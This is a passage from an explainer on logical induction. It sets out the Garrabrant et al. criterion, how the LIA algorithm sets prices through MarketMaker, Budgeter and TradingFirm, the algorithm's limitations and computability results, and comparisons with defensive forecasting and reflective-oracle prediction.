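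A subtler case from the 2016 paper involves a sentence whose price keeps swinging, say between 40 and 60 cents. A trader buys 10 shares at the low price and sells them at the high price, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. The first two rounds earn $2 and $20. The trader then spends $400 to start the third, and until it sells, it is down $378 in any world where the sentence is false. At the same point in the fourth round, it is down $3,778. The trader profits on every round but doesn't exploit the market, because its possible losses have no limit. If it instead keeps track of its holdings and never owns more than one share, it makes 20 cents on each swing, never risks more than 40 cents, and does exploit the market.

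The criterion allows traders limited gains because no computable market can prevent them. To leave no profit for anyone on the first day, a market would have to price every theorem at $1 and every refutable sentence at $0, and no program can do that for a theory like Peano arithmetic. So some sentence is always mispriced, and some very simple trader is hard-coded to make the right bet on it. We can only expect the market to stop losing money to that trader eventually.

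### Why sentences that never pay out still count

Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner as a bookmaker who pays $1 on each share of a sentence when the deductive process outputs that sentence. They warn that this picture is incomplete, because a trader can exploit a market without ever buying a sentence that pays out.

Let φ and ψ be sentences such that Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither one alone. Both are then undecidable, since refuting either would prove the other. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Before the deductive process outputs "φ or ψ", there may be plausible worlds in which both sentences are false and the trader has lost its $5. Afterwards, at least one is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is up at least $5. In worlds where both are true, it is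 up $15. If the market keeps offering these prices, the trader can keep repeating the purchase, and its gains have no limit.

Neither φ nor ψ will ever be proved, so a bookmaker who paid only on proof would never pay this trader anything. If exploitation depended on such payments, the prices could stay at 20 and 30 cents forever, even though the two sentences together are clearly underpriced. The criterion instead values shares by plausible worlds, so the prices of undecidable sentences must also be consistent with each other.

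### How it differs from the Dutch book condition

Prices that violate the laws of probability fail the classical Dutch book test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that prices that obey the laws pass it.

Both results depend on what counts as a guaranteed loss, which is hard to define for logic. If a loss counts only when someone can foresee it, a reasoner can safely give some probability to a contradiction that nobody has noticed. But if every logically inevitable loss counts, only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. One fix mentioned in the encyclopedia is to count only losses that a bettor could inflict by following a mechanical formula. The logical induction criterion is close to this, with an efficient program as the formula.

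The criterion is also more lenient about time, since it sets no deadline for correcting a price. A reasoner that assigns a 10% probability to the correct value of the 87,653rd digit of pi fails the classical test immediately. Under the new criterion, it can keep that price for a thousand days after the proof arrives, lose $900 to a trader that buys one share a day, and still be a logical inductor, provided that it eventually corrects the price.

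Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weakening of the Dutch book condition. It is weaker in most respects but stricter in one. A Dutch book has to win in every possible case, whereas a trader exploits the market if its losses are limited in all plausible worlds and its gains are unlimited in only some of them. Suppose a reasoner always gives an undecidable sentence a probability of 0. The Dutch book condition allows this, because a share in the sentence is free and pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so the reasoner isn't certain to lose. Under the logical induction criterion, a trader can take one free share every day. It never loses money, and in the worlds where the sentence is true, which always remain plausible, it gains another dollar each day, so it exploits the market.

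Philosophers have long objected that a reasoner facing a Dutch book can simply refuse to bet. Some defenders of the Dutch book argument therefore imagine a reasoner who must announce prices and let an opponent choose which side of each bet to take. In 1979 Kennedy and Chihara replied that even then a reasoner with incoherent prices might be safe, if beating it required knowing some very complicated logical truth. The logical induction framework accepts both the forced betting and this reply, so the reasoner must trade at its listed prices but only faces opponents who can find their bets efficiently.

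The threat of losing money is still a weak reason to accept the criterion, because nobody makes mathematicians bet on the twin prime conjecture. Garrabrant and his co-authors give a better reason. A trader with unlimited gains has found a pattern in the sentences that an efficient program could detect and the reasoner's probabilities had missed.

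## How does the algorithm set its prices?

Garrabrant and his co-authors built the algorithm LIA to meet the logical induction criterion. It takes any deductive process and computes a finite list of prices for each day.

Garrabrant and colleagues summarised the idea in two steps in the August 2016 slides. The algorithm can anticipate the orders of a fixed, finite group of traders and choose prices at which they mostly trade with each other and take little of the market's money. It handles every efficient trader by doing the same against a finite pool that keeps growing and eventually includes each of them.

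### Why traders must respond gradually to prices

Anticipating the orders is difficult because the prices depend on them, and traders see the day's prices before deciding what to buy.

The sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" shows how setting prices can go wrong. A trader that sees the day's price can buy one share if the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise, which makes at least 50 cents at any price the market could set. A trader with unlimited time could do the same without seeing the price, by running the market's program in advance.

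Now suppose the trader has to change its order gradually. It buys one share at 49 cents or less, sells one at 51 cents or more, and in between its order falls in a straight line from 1 to −1. At 50 cents the order is zero, so the market can choose that price and lose nothing. Narrowing the range to between 49.9 and 50.1 cents wouldn't help the trader, because a continuous order that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero somewhere between them.

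The 2016 paper ensures this by limiting what a trader's formulas may contain. The market can evaluate the formulas at any prices it is considering, and they may use only prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and a restricted form of division, 1/max(1, x), which never divides by anything smaller than 1. All of these are continuous, so every formula built from them is too. A formula therefore can't express "buy one share if the price is below 50 cents, otherwise sell one", but it can easily express a version that shifts gradually from buying to selling as the price rises past 50 cents.

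Traders lose little by having to use continuous strategies. For example, a trader that profits from a price that keeps swinging can start buying when the price is slightly low and buy its full amount once the price is clearly low. Many proofs in the 2016 paper start with a trader that has abrupt rules and then smooth those rules. Garrabrant and his co-authors interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely a trader can see prices. They also argue that something like it is necessary for a market to have accurate beliefs about its own prices.

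### MarketMaker

MarketMaker, one of LIA's three subroutines, sets the prices. It takes a single trading strategy for the day, along with all earlier prices, and returns prices at which that strategy can gain almost nothing.

Let V be a list of possible prices for the sentences the strategy trades, and T(V) the number of shares of each that it would buy at those prices. MarketMaker relies on this map, applied to each sentence separately:

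fix(V) = max(0, min(1, V + T(V)))

The map raises the price of anything the trader would buy and lowers the price of anything it would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. It adds a number of shares to a price in dollars. *Logical Induction* (2016) calls this odd, but only the direction of the change matters.

Brouwer's fixed point theorem states that a continuous map from a solid cube into itself, in any number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it was. The possible prices for k sentences form a k-dimensional cube, and fix is continuous because the trader's orders are. For a single sentence, a graph of the new price against the old one shows why the theorem holds. The curve can't start below the diagonal at 0 or end above it at 1, so it has to meet the diagonal somewhere.

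At a fixed point, adding the order leaves the price unchanged. This means the order is zero, the trader is buying at the maximum price of $1, or the trader is selling at the minimum price of $0. A share is always worth between $0 and $1, so the trade gains nothing in any world, including worlds that contradict known theorems.

A computer can't always write down the fixed point exactly, because it may be irrational. For example, if a trader orders ½ − p² shares at price p, its order is zero at a price of 1/√2, or about 0.7071. On day n, MarketMaker therefore goes through all the lists of rational prices one by one and stops at the first one that limits the trade's gain to at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars in every world. In this example, a price of 0.70 lets the trader gain up to 0.3 cents, which is acceptable on day 8, when the limit is about 0.4 cents, but not on day 9, when it is about 0.2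 cents. A price of 0.707 is acceptable through day 14.

The search always ends, because any prices close enough to the fixed point meet the limit, and some fractions are that close. Each check is also finite, since the result depends only on which of the traded sentences are true.

The daily limits on the trader's gains are $½, $¼, $⅛ and so on, and their sum never reaches $1. If MarketMaker sets prices against the same trader every day, the trader can never be ahead by $1 in any world, so it can't exploit the market.

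MarketMaker doesn't use the deductive process. If the only trader buys one share of "1+1=3" every day, the only fixed point is a price of $1, so the market gives a false sentence a probability close to 1. MarketMaker only has to set prices that keep the trader from profiting, and this price does that. Sentences that the trader's strategy doesn't trade get a price of 0, whether or not they are true. Sensible prices therefore depend on having a good mix of traders.

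### Two traders and one price

In a made-up example, two traders trade shares in one sentence at p dollars each. The first values a share at 80 cents and orders 0.8 − p shares. The second values a share at 30 cents but responds more strongly to the price, and orders 3(0.3 − p) shares.

Together the two traders order 1.7 − 4p shares, which is zero at p = 0.425. At that price, the first trader buys 0.375 shares and the second sells 0.375, so the market passes the shares from one to the other and keeps no position. The price is the average of their estimates with the second counted three times, because the second trader's orders are three times as sensitive to the price.

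If the deductive process then outputs the sentence, each share is worth $1. The first trader gains 0.375 × $0.575, or about 21.6 cents, and the second loses the same amount. If the process refutes the sentence instead, the first trader loses about 15.9 cents and the second gains that amount.

Applying fix over and over might be faster, but it would not reliably lead MarketMaker to this price. In this example, fix turns a price of p into 1.7 − 3p, held between 0 and 1. Starting at 40 cents, it gives 50 cents, then 20 cents, then alternates between $1 and $0 forever. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no general method for finding it.

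### Budgeter

MarketMaker handles one strategy at a time, so LIA has to combine its traders into a single strategy. Adding up their orders doesn't work. If one trader gained a dollar every day and another lost a dollar every day, together they would gain nothing, so MarketMaker could settle on prices that let the first trader exploit the market.

Budgeter solves this by limiting what each trader can lose. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and uses the deductive process to work out which worlds are plausible on day n. For each plausible world W, it compares two amounts. One is the loss from today's trade in that world, −W(T<sub>n</sub>). The other is the money the trader has left there, b + W(T<sub>1</sub> + … + T<sub>n−1</sub>). Budgeter then multiplies the whole trade by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

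1 / max(1, −W(T<sub>n</sub>) / (b + W(T<sub>1</sub> + … + T<sub>n−1</sub>)))

If the trader can afford its loss in every plausible world, this factor is 1 and the trade goes through unchanged. If its worst loss is twice the money it has left, the factor is one half.

For example, a trader with a $2 budget has bought one share of a sentence at 50 cents and now wants five more at 60 cents. If the sentence is false, the first share loses 50 cents, which leaves $1.50 to cover a $3 loss on the new shares. Budgeter lets the trader buy only two and a half. The next day it stops the trader permanently, because the uncut orders would have lost more than $2 in a plausible world. The ban stays even if the sentence is later proved true.

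Budgeter shrinks orders gradually so that they remain continuous. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) restates LIA more compactly, with one combined trader and one price that balances its orders. This version instead cancels any order that a trader can't afford in some plausible world. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh write that differences like this don't affect the algorithm. That is true for traders that trim their own orders, but the algorithm also has to include traders that don't.

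Suppose one trader has 40 cents left and always orders a whole share, and another has plenty of money and always sells half a share. At prices up to 40 cents, their combined order is to buy half a share. If orders a trader can't afford are cancelled, the combined order above 40 cents is to sell half a share. No price balances the two orders, and neither 0 nor $1 is a fixed point. Under Budgeter, the first trader can still buy 0.4/p shares once the price p passes $0.40. At 80 cents this is half a share, so the two traders can trade with each other.

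### How a proof changes a price

Apart from what the traders work out themselves, proofs enter the algorithm only through Budgeter. The earlier pair of traders shows how this affects prices. Suppose the second trader has a budget of $1, both traders keep the same formulas, and the deductive process outputs the sentence on day 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume also that the two traders have equal weight and the market finds exact fixed points.

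| Day | Second trader's money left before trading | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | 42.5 cents |
| 2 | 78 cents | 42.5 cents |
| 3 | 57 cents | 42.5 cents |
| 4 | 35 cents | 42.5 cents |
| 5 | 14 cents | 51.6 cents |
| 6 | none | 80 cents |

The proof arrives on day 2, but the price doesn't move for three more days. The second trader keeps selling shares that are certain to be worth $1, and loses about 21.6 cents a day. On day 5, Budgeter cuts the second trader's order because that trader can't cover the full loss, and the price rises. On day 6, only the first trader is left, and the price goes to that trader's estimate of 80 cents.

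That price is still too low for a proved sentence, and it stays there until a better trader joins, such as one that buys a share every day at any price. The combined order would then be positive even at $1, so MarketMaker would set the price at or very near $1.

A proof changes a sentence's price indirectly, by taking money away from traders who bet against the sentence. The price moves as their orders shrink. In their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that this way of updating beliefs is "not very transparent". They thought there might be a more principled account of how a single new fact should change a reasoner's probabilities.

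### TradingFirm

TradingFirm combines all the traders into one. This requires a list of every efficient trader, but no program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. The 2016 paper uses a standard solution, which is to pair every possible program with every polynomial. On day n, the algorithm runs each program only for the number of steps that its polynomial allows. A program that doesn't finish in time, or whose output isn't a valid strategy, trades nothing that day. Every entry on the list is then efficient, and every efficient trader appears at least once, paired with a polynomial large enough for it.

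On day n, TradingFirm uses the first n traders on the list. It runs a copy of each under every whole-dollar budget, and multiplies the orders of trader number k with budget b by 2<sup>−(k+b)</sup>. The first trader's $1 copy gets a weight of one quarter, and the tenth trader's $5 copy gets 1/32,768. There are infinitely many budgets, but a trader can have lost only a limited amount by day n. All its copies above a certain budget therefore place the same order, and the program can add them up in one step.

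TradingFirm needs every size of budget because nobody knows in advance how much a good trader will lose before it starts to win. As a bad trader loses money, its $1 copy stops first, then its $2 copy, and so on. Each further dollar of loss halves the total weight of the copies still trading, so the trader's influence shrinks quickly but never reaches zero.

A copy of trader k with budget b can lose at most b dollars, and its weight reduces that to b × 2<sup>−(k+b)</sup>. These limits add up to $2 over all traders and budgets, so the combined trader, TradingFirm, can lose at most $2.

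On day n, LIA runs TradingFirm on the earlier prices to combine the traders' strategies into one, with Budgeter limiting each trader. MarketMaker then finds prices at which this combined strategy gains at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars, and LIA uses them as the day's probabilities.

### Why no efficient trader can exploit it

The proof assumes that some efficient trader does exploit LIA's prices and shows that this is impossible.

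1. The trader is somewhere on TradingFirm's list, at position k. TradingFirm ignores its trades before day k, but those can have been worth only some fixed amount, so its later trades still exploit the market.
2. Those trades have bounded losses, so some whole-dollar budget b is larger than any loss they ever suffer. Budgeter never changes the orders of the copy with that budget.
3. TradingFirm holds 2<sup>−(k+b)</sup> of whatever that copy holds, and all the other copies together lose at most $2. A fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited, so TradingFirm exploits the market too.
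4. But MarketMaker chose every day's prices against TradingFirm, which is therefore never ahead by as much as $1.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so no such trader exists.

The same steps give a limit on what any one trader can win. If trader number k never loses as much as b dollars after it joins, its winnings from then on stay below 3 × 2<sup>k+b</sup> dollars. For the tenth trader and a budget of $5, the limit is $98,304. For the thousandth trader, it has more than 300 digits. These limits satisfy the criterion because they are finite, but they are too large to guarantee good probabilities soon. A pattern that only a trader far down the list would notice may go uncorrected for an extremely long time.

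The argument uses little beyond Brouwer's theorem and the sums of a few series, so a patient reader can check it by hand. Nobody appears to have published a computer-checked version.

### Running time

LIA is far too slow to be useful. If the traders trade on ten sentences and MarketMaker tries only whole-cent prices, there are more than 10<sup>20</sup> possible price lists, and it may have to check each one against as many as 1,024 worlds. Whole cents soon become too coarse, because the allowed gain on day 20 is about a millionth of a dollar. Budgeter slows LIA further because its formula contains a copy of the trader's formula for each plausible world, and the number of worlds can double with each new sentence.

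Garrabrant and his co-authors chose their definitions to make the proofs clear, and they call the running time of logical inductors "abysmal". They don't give a running time for LIA, because it depends heavily on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions. Better engineering could help only up to a point, because a market has to run for longer than any efficient trader can.

*Logical Induction* suggests a trade-off between how long a market computes each day and how many days its prices take to settle, but leaves others to work out what the trade-off is.

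In every logical inductor, the price of a theorem approaches $1, but no program can calculate how long that will take for every theorem. Suppose a program could take any sentence of Peano arithmetic and any margin, and return a day after which, if the sentence is a theorem, its price would stay within that margin of $1. Then another program could run two searches side by side to decide whether any sentence is a theorem, and no program can decide this.

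The first search looks for a proof, and the second looks for a day on which the price is further from $1 than the promised margin allows. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If it isn't a theorem, the price settles somewhere below $1, as Garrabrant and his co-authors prove separately, so the second search succeeds once it tries a small enough margin. One of the two searches always finishes, so the program could decide whether any sentence is a theorem of Peano arithmetic. No program can do that, so the promised days can't be computable.

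Someone watching a logical inductor can't tell from a price of 60 cents whether a sentence is unprovable or the market just needs more time. A faster computer wouldn't solve this problem.

### Running the algorithm

Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* is a small working version of the algorithm that follows the 2016 construction directly and puts simplicity ahead of efficiency. The user supplies a trading algorithm with each new observation, and the program looks for prices that will withstand it. The program is practical to run because it doesn't list every possible trader, but it has no protection against traders that nobody has supplied, so it isn't a full logical inductor.

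The package comes with an example that makes two updates. After the first, "the sky is blue" has a price of $1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" has a price of $0, even though the second sentence is true whenever the first is. After the second update, the prices are swapped. The logical induction criterion permits prices like these on any finite number of days, so a two-update example can't show whether a program will later reason well.

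## What does the result leave unsolved?

In the 2016 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues call logical induction "a partial solution" to the problem of reasoning under logical uncertainty. They assessed it against their own list of seventeen desiderata and claimed that it meets the first twelve. No method that meets the first two can meet the thirteenth. They conceded that logical induction does not meet the next two, and they called the last two "interesting but unclear".

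| | Desideratum | Verdict | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computable | Yes | Far too slow to use |
| 2 | Coherent given unlimited time | Yes | No way to know how close a price is |
| 3 | Roughly coherent before then | Yes | For patterns an efficient program can list, and only eventually |
| 4 | Uses frequencies | Yes | Eventually, where no efficient method does better |
| 5 | Calibrated | Yes | The average error may keep growing and shrinking |
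| 6 | No certainty without proof | Yes | In the limit; any one day's price may be $0 or $1 |
| 7 | Some probability for every consistent theory a program can list | Yes | In the limit |
| 8 | Predicts as well as Solomonoff's ideal | Yes | In the limit, up to a constant factor |
| 9 | Roughly Bayesian | Yes | No guarantee when the condition is false |
| 10 | Knows its own beliefs | Yes | Eventually, within a small margin |
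| 11 | Expects its later beliefs to be better | Yes | In most cases |
| 12 | No Dutch book in practice | Yes | Against efficient traders only |
| 13 | Grows certain of a general claim as instances pile up | No | Impossible alongside 1 and 2 |
| 14 | Efficient | No | |
| 15 | Spends effort on what a decision needs | No | |
| 16 | Sensible answers about impossible cases | Unclear | |
| 17 | Credits a new theory for old evidence | Unclear | |

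Garrabrant and his co-authors admit there is "ample room to disagree" about desiderata that their algorithm meets only in the long run. Calibration is an example. Ideally, the average gap between prices and outcomes would shrink to zero and stay there. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, points out that the 2016 paper's general theorem on calibration guarantees only that the gap keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero. It can grow in between. It might be a tenth of a percentage point after a million sentences, 20 points after ten million, and a tenth again later. The 2016 paper does prove that the gap settles at zero if each answer can be worked out before the next prediction counts. The problem comes from late answers, as in the earlier example of coins revealed only after many predictions.

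### Certainty about general claims

Desideratum 13 is Gaifman's learning condition, and Sawin and Demski showed that no computable method can satisfy it. A logical inductor fails it for the consistency of Peano arithmetic, for example. Consistency means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can prove this for each particular number. Gaifman's condition would then push the price of the general claim to $1, but a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic settles on a price below $1.

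In a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, the price of the statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent" settles below $1, however many proofs are checked without finding a contradiction, because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Garrabrant and colleagues do prove something close. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's confidence on day n that no contradiction has a proof shorter than f(n) symbols approaches certainty as n increases.

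A reasoner can accept every instance of a general claim about numbers and still doubt the claim, because the axioms of Peano arithmetic don't guarantee that 0, 1, 2 and so on are the only numbers. Some structures obey every axiom but also contain extra elements beyond all the ordinary numbers, and in some of these an extra element counts as a proof of a contradiction. A reasoner who has only the axioms to go on can't rule these structures out. Mercier and colleagues explain why such doubt may still seem perverse. People often think of a general claim as being about a list, so that "all swans are white" means the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. They prove that if the list contains everything there is, Gaifman's condition follows from the ordinary laws of probability.

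So this failure is a price of being computable and coherent, and any rival method with those two properties would pay it as well.

### Choosing what to think about

A faster version of LIA would solve the efficiency problem, but it still wouldn't let anyone choose which questions to work on. Someone curious about Goldbach's conjecture would look for claims that might imply or refute it and ignore the rest of mathematics. Nobody can direct LIA in this way. It prices whatever its traders trade that day, so a person who wants to know whether quicksort will beat mergesort on one dataset has to wait until the market prices that claim.

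Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program with a limited budget could direct the reasoning. It would consult a partly trained logical inductor about which facts are likely to bear on Goldbach's conjecture, and would sometimes choose to train the inductor further. They call this idea purely speculative. It also leaves the problem unsolved, because the separate program would have to decide how much computation to give each question.

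To address efficiency, Logical Induction proposes an experiment with a narrow subject and a small collection of very fast traders. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, would be used to find prices that roughly balance the traders' orders. The paper leaves open, as an empirical question, whether the result would learn to respect logical patterns. The reason it gives for hope is a comparison with Solomonoff's theory of prediction. No computer can carry out that theory, but versions of its basic recipe, which is to consult many experts, reward accuracy and penalise complexity, are common and useful in machine learning. That is encouraging, but it isn't evidence about markets in logical sentences.

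### Reasoning from a false premise

In 1993, a mathematician could have given an informative answer to the question of what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. There would be a non-modular elliptic curve, which number theorists expected not to exist. A year later the theorem had a proof, so assuming it false led to a contradiction. In formal logic anything follows from a contradiction, so 1=2 became a correct answer too, though the 1993 answer still seems better.

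One might expect a logical inductor to give the 1993 answer, since before the proof arrives its prices have to allow for Fermat's Last Theorem being false. Its conditional probability for "there is a non-modular elliptic curve" given "Fermat was wrong" is the price of both claims together divided by the price of "Fermat was wrong". If those prices are 0.9 cents and 1 cent, the conditional probability is 90%.

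A logical inductor's probability for A given B is the price of a share in "A and B" divided by the price of a share in B. If B is disproved, both prices go to zero, but their ratio can still vary. Prices of 0.0009 and 0.001 cents give 90%, while prices of 0.0001 and 0.001 cents give 10%. Both shares are now worthless in every plausible world, so no trader can make money by correcting a bad ratio. Garrabrant and his co-authors say they have no guarantee that these conditional probabilities are reasonable. This matters for decision theory because an agent that considers an action it won't take is also reasoning from a false premise.

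### Credit for old evidence

Desideratum 17 comes from a puzzle about Mercury's orbit. Because the orbit's drift was already known, a perfect Bayesian couldn't count it as new evidence for general relativity. Garrabrant and his co-authors say logical inductors solve the problem "in a weak sense", since they keep getting better at finding patterns in data they have already seen.

The construction of LIA shows how weak that sense is. The thousandth trader on its list can't trade before day 1,000. Suppose this trader follows a rule that would have predicted every earlier result perfectly. Its program can use those results to decide what to buy, but it gets no money for having fit them. Its $1 copy starts with a weight of 2<sup>−1001</sup>, which depends only on its place on the list, and can gain influence only by making money on new sentences.

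A harder problem is how to think of a theory in the first place, as Einstein did. LIA only runs through every efficient program in turn.

### No guarantee on any given day

The most damaging objection to logical induction as a theory of good reasoning is that the criterion does not constrain prices on any particular day. Changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it is a logical inductor. A market could price every sentence at 50 cents for a trillion days, then switch to LIA's prices, and still be a logical inductor.

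Mercier and colleagues object in a similar way to probabilities that a program reaches only in the limit. They reject the defence that statisticians also rely on results that hold exactly only for infinitely large samples. Statisticians, they argue, know roughly how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows, and sensible ones don't trust the result otherwise.

A logical inductor reaches the right limit, and its prices also come to reflect patterns before the proofs arrive. This is an advantage over older methods, but it too happens only eventually.

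LIA, unlike the criterion, has a finite limit on its mistakes. Suppose a trader can generate a series of theorems. Whenever the next one costs less than 90 cents, the trader buys a share and waits for the proof before buying again. It earns at least 10 cents each time and always risks less than $1. If it is tenth on LIA's list, its total winnings stay below $6,144, so it can make fewer than 61,440 such purchases before the market learns the pattern. If it is first, it can make fewer than 120.

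But the limit is on the number of purchases, and each purchase may tie up the trader's money until the theorem is proved. In the meantime, the market can keep underpricing other theorems in the series without losing money to the trader.

### Could any method do better?

Mercier and colleagues proved in 2026 that no program can compute coherent probabilities for Peano arithmetic to whatever accuracy is requested. Such a program would have removed the need to wait for a limit.

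No program can compute, to any desired accuracy, coherent probabilities for all sentences of arithmetic that give the axioms probability 1. If one could, another program could use it to go through the sentences one by one, choosing either the sentence or its negation so that all the choices so far had a joint probability above zero. At least one of the two options always qualifies, and the program would eventually find one that does by computing the probabilities more and more accurately. The choices would form a consistent theory that settles every question in arithmetic and that a computer could list, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

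No program can approximate the probabilities from one side either. Suppose a program could produce lower bounds that converge to the probability of every sentence. The probability of a sentence is 1 minus the probability of its negation, so lower bounds for the negation give upper bounds for the sentence. Together, the two bounds would let us compute the probability to any accuracy, which is impossible by the first argument.

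The remaining option is probabilities that a program reaches only in the limit. Mercier and colleagues construct such probabilities by going through all the sentences and adding each to the axioms unless it contradicts what is already there. A sentence gets probability 1 if it ends up in the resulting theory and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging the probabilities from several such theories can give values between 0 and 1.

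They don't discuss logical induction, but the theorem applies to it. A logical inductor's limiting prices are coherent, so no program can compute them or bound them all from one side. The theorem still allows a sequence of approximations like the inductor's daily prices. In this respect, LIA's limit is as accessible as coherent probabilities over arithmetic can be. A better algorithm could learn particular patterns much sooner, but no algorithm could guarantee a rate of convergence for all the prices.

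Mercier and colleagues end by calling for a computable probability function that learns logic over time. They suggest using "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that may contain hidden contradictions, and requiring only that a reasoner who has learned A and "if A then B" can conclude B. The plausible worlds in the 2016 paper "Logical Induction" closely match this description. Any plausible world that makes A and "if A then B" true also makes B true, though LIA's prices fully satisfy this constraint only in the limit.

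They also want probabilities for languages richer than arithmetic, because physics needs more mathematics than Peano arithmetic supplies, and they expect this to be harder. The richer language makes little difference to LIA, because LIA receives only a stream of facts from a deductive process, such as "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true", and treats the theorems of set theory the same way as those of arithmetic.

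### Is it the right criterion?

A logical inductor's prices can never stop changing altogether. If they did, they would equal their own limit and so be both coherent and computable, which the theorem on computing probabilities rules out. For the same reason, a market that offered the perfect final prices from the first day wouldn't count as a logical inductor.

The logical induction criterion rejects the beliefs that every reasoner who meets it is heading towards, which seems strange for a standard of rationality. Researchers who have worked on the question say that dropping the rule that a market has to be computable doesn't help, because an efficient trader could still make unlimited money from the final prices. Some have therefore suggested weakening the criterion so that it accepts fixed, perfected beliefs.

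The proposed weakening comes with a second change, a stricter definition that would require a single algorithm to succeed with every deductive process, as LIA does. The 2016 criterion applies to one deductive process at a time. Because any such process is a program, a market could have a copy of it built in, ignore all incoming proofs, and still meet the criterion. That market would be no use if it were connected to a different source of theorems.

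According to an unpublished proof, any method that meets the weakened criterion for every deductive process also meets the original. If the proof is correct, the choice between the two criteria matters much less than requiring the method to work for every deductive process. LIA meets the original criterion for every deductive process, so neither weakening the criterion nor adding this requirement would affect it.

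The choice of traders is harder to defend as more than a convention. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a strength that their method works with many kinds of traders, including linear-time traders, traders whose orders follow simpler formulas, and traders that receive random true-or-false values drawn according to the prices instead of the prices themselves. But each choice gives a different standard of good reasoning, because it changes which patterns a reasoner has to learn.

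Even with the class of traders fixed, the criterion doesn't settle what to believe about an undecidable sentence. The sentence's price must converge to a value strictly between $0 and $1 that is consistent with the prices of related sentences, but that value can depend on how heavily the algorithm weights each trader. Bayesians face the same complaint about their choice of prior and usually reply that evidence eventually overwhelms it, but no proof or refutation of an undecidable sentence will ever arrive to do that.

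### Rival theories

The work closest to logical induction comes from the theory of prediction. In 2005, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced defensive forecasting, in which a forecaster chooses each probability so that no continuous betting strategy can win an unlimited amount. MarketMaker uses much the same idea, but defensive forecasting applies it to observed events rather than logical sentences.

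Logical induction also relies on narrow traders, such as the one that only compares the prices of a sentence and its double negation. Most methods that combine experts, including Solomonoff induction, require each expert to predict everything. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the use of narrow traders one of the main reasons the framework works.

Vanessa Kosoy reached a similar idea in *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017) without formal logic. An incomplete model describes some features of the world and leaves the others unspecified. Mathematically, it is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. According to Kusum's summary of the main theorem, for any countable family of such models that meets certain conditions, there is a forecaster whose predictions almost surely converge to agree with every model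 in the family that is true of the data.

This is hard even when the pattern is simple. Suppose every second bit in a stream repeats the one before it, and the other bits follow no rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that Solomonoff's ideal predictor can fail to learn the repetition. They chose the free bits based on the predictor's own forecasts so that it would be unsure about the repeated bits infinitely often.

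Kusum proves that a variant of Solomonoff's predictor does learn such rules. Suppose a second predictor forecasts each repeated bit with certainty and copies the variant's forecasts everywhere else. Each time the variant gives a repeated bit only a 50% chance, the probability it gives the whole sequence halves relative to the second predictor's. The variant is a weighted mixture of all the hypotheses in its class, so if the second predictor is among them, its probability for the sequence can't exceed the variant's by more than a factor of about 2<sup>K</sup>, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule. The variant can therefore give a repeated bit a 50% chance only about K times, plus a constant.

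The argument fails for the ordinary Solomonoff predictor because its forecasts are too hard for any hypothesis in its class to reproduce. Kusum avoids this problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can ask whether a given randomised program outputs 1 with a probability above a given threshold. The programs they ask about can themselves consult the oracle. If the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

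An oracle that can answer at random deals with self-reference in much the same way as continuous trading does. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer by flipping a fair coin, so that the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. A market pricing the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" ends up near 50 cents for the same reason.

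Kusum's result covers rules that give only a range, such as "the chance of a 1 is between 20% and 40%". For a rule that takes K bits to describe, the total squared distance between the forecasts and the range, over all time, is on average at most (K + C) × (ln 2)/2, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. If K is 100 and we ignore C, the predictor should miss the range by more than 10 percentage points at most about 3,500 times. By contrast, LIA's limits grow exponentially with a trader's place on the list, and that place can grow exponentially with the length of the trader's program. Kusum also proves calibration on every sequence, with an average error that converges to zero.

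These stronger guarantees depend on easier conditions. In Kusum's setting, the predictor sees each outcome before it makes the next forecast, whereas a proof may take arbitrarily long to arrive. Undecidable sentences never produce an outcome, so a theory about streams of observations doesn't constrain their probabilities. That may not matter to someone who cares only about predictions that can eventually be checked, but a logical inductor has to give consistent prices to undecidable sentences too.

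The oracle is a more serious obstacle to treating this as a rival answer to the same problem. No program can compute a reflective oracle, although a program can approach one through successive guesses. The oracle also gives the correct output of any program that is certain to finish, without running it. For example, it immediately gives the output of a program that prints 1 if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 and 0 otherwise. A reasoner with such an oracle can be unsure about coin tosses and other reasoners, but never has to guess a digit of pi.

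## Who accepted it as a solution, and on what grounds?

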